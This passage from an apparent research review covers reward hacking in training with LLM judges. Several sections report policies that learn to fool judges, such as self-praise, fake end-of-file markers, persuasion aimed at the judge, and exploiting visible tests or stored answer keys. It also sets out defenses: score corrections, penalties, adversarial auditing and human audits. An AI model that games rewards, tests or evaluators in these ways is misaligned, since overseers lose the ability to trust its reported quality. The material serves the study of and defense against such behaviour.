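| 1.5 billion, 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5 billion, 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

The judge in the first row was exploited sooner than the one in the second, and the third sooner than the fourth, whereas the gap account predicts that the first and third would last at least as long as the judges they are compared with. Across all 12 combinations, the depth of exploitation late in training also correlated more strongly with the judge's AUC (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) than with the gap (−0.30, with an interval that included zero).

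Twelve combinations are too few to settle whether the gap or the judge's AUC correlates more strongly with exploitation. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC, rescaled, minus one of two constants, so the two measures largely rise and fall together. The interval for the difference between their correlations included zero for both the depth and the speed of exploitation. When only the policy changed, the larger policy reached the halfway point sooner than the smaller one with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but not with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

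The study also barely tests the case that most concerns supporters of the gap account, a policy stronger than its judge. The judge was smaller than the policy in only one of the 12 combinations, and it could still solve about as many of the problems (58.5%, against the policy's 61%). That policy covered 98% of the distance with the smaller judge and 96.5% with a larger one, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

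For now, the evidence supports choosing the judge that best separates right from wrong among the policy's own answers. Judge size is not a good substitute, because the share covered ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo 2 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The result may not extend to fine-tuned judges. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited the more accurate judge, which was fine-tuned, more than the less accurate one.

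None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on test problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for truly correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' errors probably explain its lack of progress. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with correct rewards.

### Self-play

Some training methods have a model judge its own answers without reference answers or human labels. Chenyu Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using Qwen3-4B on the same kind of grade-school math. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them, and then trained on pairs to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, its judge accepted 94% of the answers to new problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

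Accuracy was that low because Zhou had the model answer in a short format without first working through the problem. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, here about 80 points. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before self-play, and afterwards its judge overstated accuracy by only about nine points. As with the hard problems in the exposure study, the risk is greatest where the policy is usually wrong.

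The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Rewarding only answers that all three of these model families accepted did not help. The policy learned to produce answers that all three accepted, and Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

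How well such answers work on another judge seems to depend on the judge that shaped them. Haosen Wang tested the wrong answers from his experiments on a small Llama judge. Those that had worked on the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, while those that had worked on stronger Qwen judges partly worked. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

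Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them without seeing an answer, so its errors as a judge did not come from a lack of ability. When told to recompute the solution before judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1%, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time. It had apparently been skipping the calculation when it saw a plausible answer. Having the judge write down its own answer first requires problems it can solve and answers that either match or do not, so the remedy does not transfer directly to essays or advice.

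### Rubrics and open-ended answers

For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric and reward the policy for how well its answers meet it. Wang and colleagues' experiment rewarding self-praise was one of eight such settings. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer medical questions, and in each setting they added a bonus for one of four irrelevant features: self-praise, a particular format, certain words, or phrases that wish the reader well. Because the bonus was separate from the rubric score, they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus.

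The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it in time, which fits the idea of exposure. The table shows when exploitation began in each of the six settings. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

| Feature with a bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
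|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Good wishes | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, models began exploiting a feature sooner the more strongly it correlated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces the features they contain, while answers with a feature typical of poor answers lose reward for their poor quality. Six settings are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how common the features were at the start.

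Once exploitation began, its growth rate seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced each of three features at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. Its share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

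The harm did not always appear on other benchmarks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following that a program can check, the model trained on instructions without a bonus scored 33.3, while the one trained to praise itself scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, but that judge may also have favored self-praise.

### Judges that reason before scoring

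A reasoning judge writes an analysis before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with judges that score directly. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the true standard, much like the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores and used each judge to train policies on general user requests.

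| Judge used for training | Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Eventually fall |
| The same, given rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | Eventually fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Eventually fall |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rise to high levels |
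| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Rise to high levels |

No one could have predicted these results from the agreement figures. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and one of the two with the lowest did not, at least according to the gold judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline in gold scores but did not prevent it.

The success of the reasoning judges was misleading. When the researchers read answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found text written to persuade a judge instead of helping the user. The gold judge gave this text high scores even after the researchers tried several times to strengthen the judge's instructions against manipulation. GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, also rated the policy highly, preferring its answers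 to those of the comparison model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. This result placed the small policy above several of the previous year's leading models.

Judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning may have also learned its weaknesses, so answers that scored well with them also scored well with the gold judge. The experiment shows that reward hacking can also raise the score from a separate, much larger judge, so it does not establish that training with reasoning judges produces better answers. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the answers, and all of the more than 100 they inspected used the same strategy.

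## Reducing and checking error while scores are being optimized

Someone who optimizes a judge's scores can reduce the effect of error by changing the scores, the training objective, the amount of optimization, or the judge itself. A remedy that works against random error can be useless or harmful against errors that the policy can learn to exploit, and most researchers have tested their remedies against only one kind. In the review by Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during actual training.

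### Adjusting the score

Shrinking scores toward the average, with less reliable scores shrunk more, makes the predicted gain realistic, but it changes the order of answers only when some scores are more reliable than others. Under GRPO, it has no effect if the scores for all answers to a prompt are equally reliable, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage.

When texts come from different groups, the result of shrinking scores depends on which average they are shrunk toward. Suppose legal pages average 2, science pages average 4, and reliability is 0.36 within each group. Shrinking toward the group averages moves a legal page's score from 5 to 3.08 and a science page's from 4.5 to 4.18. These are the best estimates if science pages really are two points better on average. If the gap exists only because the judge scores scientific prose too high, shrinkage has ranked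 a good legal page below a worse science page.

Adjusting for length or style can also remove real quality. The usual method fits a regression of the judge's score on length and subtracts the fitted effect, but

slope of judge's score = slope of target + slope of judge's error

If the judge's scores rise by 0.8 points per 100 words and careful coders' scores rise by 0.5, the judge's error is 0.3 points per 100 words. The other 0.5 reflects the extra information in longer answers, so subtracting the full 0.8 would penalize answers for being more informative. Regressing the difference between judge and human scores (judge minus human) on length in the calibration sample estimates the error alone. This estimate will be too low if the coders also reward padding, and it may not hold for answers much longer than those in the sample.

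These adjustments cover only the properties someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to insert fake end-of-file markers, invent requirements that its answer met, and praise itself. On Arena-Hard, it beat the comparison models more than 95% of the time. With the benchmark's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, it still scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 and 86.8.

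### Correcting the training reward

For a yes/no judge with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict (1 or 0) with

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / J

As with the rescaled labels in Egami and Shin's method, the corrected values average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. But standard GRPO cancels this correction too, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. If t is the estimated share of right answers,

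variance of true rewards = variance of corrected rewards − [t × s(1 − s) + (1 − t) × f(1 − f)] / J²

The subtracted term is the variance that the judge's random errors add. In the running example, with 60% of answers right, the result is 0.481 − 0.241 = 0.240, which matches the true variance of 0.6 × 0.4. In small groups the estimate is rough and can be negative, so the method sets a minimum value for it.

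Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so part of the correction remains. Subtracting the group's mean still cancels f, leaving only a multiplication by 1/J. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, this does not change which answers training favors. When training includes a KL penalty, the multiplication gives the reward more weight against it, which counteracts the permanent loss that judge errors can cause in that setting.

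To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues held out 20% of a set of grade-school math problems and altered the numbers in half the correct answers. They then trained small policies using Dr. GRPO and two existing reward models.

| Policy | Reward model | J | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
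| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |

On programming, where J was only 0.24, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. With standard GRPO, the full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's math accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers also tried rescaling the verdicts without changing the divisor. By their argument, this should have no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. Gains of two or three points could therefore be due to chance, though the 6.7-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

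The correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of confident wrong answers. The corrected reward for a confident wrong answer then averages (0.90 − 0.20)/0.70 = 1, the same as for a right answer. The correction also widens the gap in average reward between confident and ordinary wrong answers from 0.70 to 1.00.

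Updating the error rates during training would make matters worse, because once confident wrong answers have spread and J has fallen to 0.06, dividing by J multiplies every difference in reward by about 17. Estimating separate rates for confident answers would reveal the problem but not fix it. The judge accepts 90% of these answers whether they are right or wrong, so the correction would divide by a J of zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet tested these corrections in training against an error that the policy can exploit.

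*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested five alternatives to plain GRPO on math problems with half the reference answers wrong. One was a noise correction that received the true error rates. None was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct references. The noise correction uses a single pair of error rates, which cannot fix rewards that are reversed on only some questions.

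They found the same with real mistakes in a dataset of database queries. Two of the researchers checked 600 reference queries, with a third settling disputes, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the original, while the noise correction did not consistently help.

### Limiting how far optimization goes

*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, gives the formula for the policy that best balances the score against a KL penalty of weight β:

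final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.70 higher, it becomes about twice as likely as the other with a β of 1 and about 1,100 times as likely with a β of 0.1. The effect is the same whether the 0.70 comes from quality or from judge error, so a stronger penalty (a larger β) limits both the harm and the benefit.

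Both effects appear in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The team trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math, with either an exact check or a small LLM judge as the reward. The judge was given the right answer, but policies still learned to fool it with extra brackets and web-page tags.

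| Reward | Policy (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but it cost the smaller model eight points when the reward was accurate.

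Gradient regularization, the method in the last column, penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the average score responds to small changes in the policy. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the score, which Ackermann and colleagues argue are often judge errors. They acknowledge that a judge's scores can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, where their method might encourage reward hacking. A mild but consistent preference for confident answers could be an error of this kind.

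Early stopping keeps the objective unchanged and ends training before the judge's errors outweigh the real gains. In the unpenalized run with the smaller model and the LLM judge, accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept climbing, so the score could not be used to decide when to stop. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is no safer, because the point at which the training reward and the true reward separate varies. It was about 250 steps in one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed and about 450 in another, and it varied even more in Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments.

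Stopping early may not be enough either. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on general instructions and stopped every run early, based on win rates. The unpenalized model with 3 billion parameters then won 44.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. (GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training preferences and these verdicts.)

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking with judges that score without reasoning. With their best reasoning judges, a stopping rule based on the gold judge's score would never have ended training, because the policy had learned to produce outputs that the gold judge also overrated.

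### Changing the judge

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on the same three problems, including sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) and code gaming (exploiting visible tests instead of solving the task). The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming |
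|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Training without a remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model that separates out length (ODIN) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on discovered exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
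| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

An ensemble, which averages several reward models, reduced all three problems but left code gaming more than ten times as common as before training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles effectively reduced reward hacking. But shared errors keep the effective number of judges low, and a policy can learn to score highly with every member, as it did in Zhou's self-play experiment.

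Retraining the judge on exploits targets errors that a policy has already found. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, retraining prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it. But a new search found strings that the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

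Adversarial auditing starts by training a policy, called the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier, called the Auditor, learns to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns reward for evading the Auditor, so both keep adapting. The developers then train the real policy with

reward = judge's score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

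where γ, set to 2 or 3, controls how severe the reduction is. In tests on high-scoring answers, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

In the table, this method did best on all three problems and kept almost all the gain in helpfulness. Its designers produced these results themselves and used GPT-4 to classify code gaming. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and the Auditor does not learn during the real training. The method was much weaker against exploits the Auditor had not been trained on. In a separate test, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

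Simple rules can stop some failures more reliably than a better judge can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the entire rubric. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s had a lower average error against the reference ratings (0.92) than the judge's real scores (0.96), so the software kept the new instructions. A rule that rejects any output without ratings would have caught this.

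In Wahi's current system, such a rule overrides any LLM approval. Another safeguard is to plant test cases that no system could pass legitimately, so that a perfect score indicates cheating. Wahi had seen agents with a real pass rate of 68% reach 100% by reading stored answer keys.

Rules work only for properties that a program can check, and policies can exploit these rules too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

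### Labeling what the policy now writes

A judge's error rates change as the policy changes, so people need to label new outputs as training goes on. Most of the outputs they label should be ones the judge accepted, because reward hacking appears among those.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen accepted answers from the starting policy and 200 from the trained one.

| | Before training | After training |
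|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers labeled | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers among them | 10 | 40 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 20% |
| 95% interval | 2.7% to 9.0% | 15.0% to 26.1% |

The share of wrong answers has risen by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

The policy may still have improved. If the judge accepted 62% of all answers before training and 90% afterwards, the share of answers that are both accepted and right rose from 59% to 72%. Only about 13 points of the 28-point rise in acceptance are therefore real improvement. If the judge had accepted only 70% afterwards, the share that are both accepted and right would have fallen to 56%. These figures leave out right answers that the judge rejected, so labeling some rejected answers too, perhaps 50 each time, would help. That sample can also show whether the judge is rejecting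 right answers of a particular kind.

A stopping rule is more useful if the developer sets it before seeing any results. One rule is to continue training only if the upper end of the interval is below 15%, which with 200 labels means at most 20 wrong answers. The starting policy passes and the trained one fails, so the developer would return to the last version that passed. This rule stops training by mistake in about one audit in a thousand if the true share of wrong answers is still 5%, and lets training continue in about 3% of audits if the share has reached 15%. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong accepted answer does.

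The coders should work blind, as in an agreement study, and label old and new answers in one shuffled batch. If they labeled the new answers later and became stricter over time, the new policy would look worse than it is. Coders who mislabel 5% of right answers as wrong could alone account for the 10 wrong answers found before training, but not for the increase to 40.

A random sample can miss rare exploits. If a pattern appears in 1% of accepted answers, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 200 will contain no examples of it. People should therefore also read the highest-scoring answers and any that match patterns from an exposure audit, but leave these out of the estimated rate. If the sampling rates for accepted and rejected answers are known, prediction-powered inference can also use the labels from the random sample to correct the policy's average score.

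### Keeping human judgment outside the loop

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search and retrieval systems, argues that no automated safeguard can replace these labels. Anything a developer can build into an evaluator, such as a panel of judges or a set of varied prompts, can also become part of the system under evaluation. Once many systems use the judge's signal, a leaderboard measures how closely they imitate the judge. The essay accepts that optimizing for a judge often produces results people also prefer. But it objects to treating one successful validation as permanent, and recommends new human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle.

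The experiments with retrained judges and multiple model families support this argument, since further optimization defeated both safeguards. A safeguard can still be useful if it makes exploits rarer or harder to find. Adversarial auditing remained effective throughout the training runs that Beigi and colleagues report, but they did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor.

Human judgment has weaknesses too. Zhu and Kang had to correct reference queries that came from human annotators. Policies may also learn to fool people. Beigi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one of Wahi's projects, a single corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules.

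Cost also leads developers back to automated labels. For the code-rating project, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39. Wahi admits that this repeats the arrangement the paper criticizes, and says the alternative was no benchmark.

How developers use human labels affects both problems. If the labels serve as rewards, the policy trains directly on the coders' mistakes, and the number of labels grows quickly. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, preventing a collapse required a perfectly accurate reward on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the checker. In a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each, using human labels on every second step would take 38,400 labels. Ten audits, each covering 200 accepted and 50 rejected answers,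 would take 2,500 labels, or 5,000 if two coders labeled every answer.

Using coders' labels only to decide whether training continues favors answers that exploit the coders' weak points much less strongly. Some of this effect remains, because choosing the version that did best in an audit also favors answers that happen to fool the coders. Using new coders for the final audit reduces this problem, as does giving coders reference answers, tools and enough time to check the work. If they still cannot tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, a low error count may only mean that the policy has become more persuasive.
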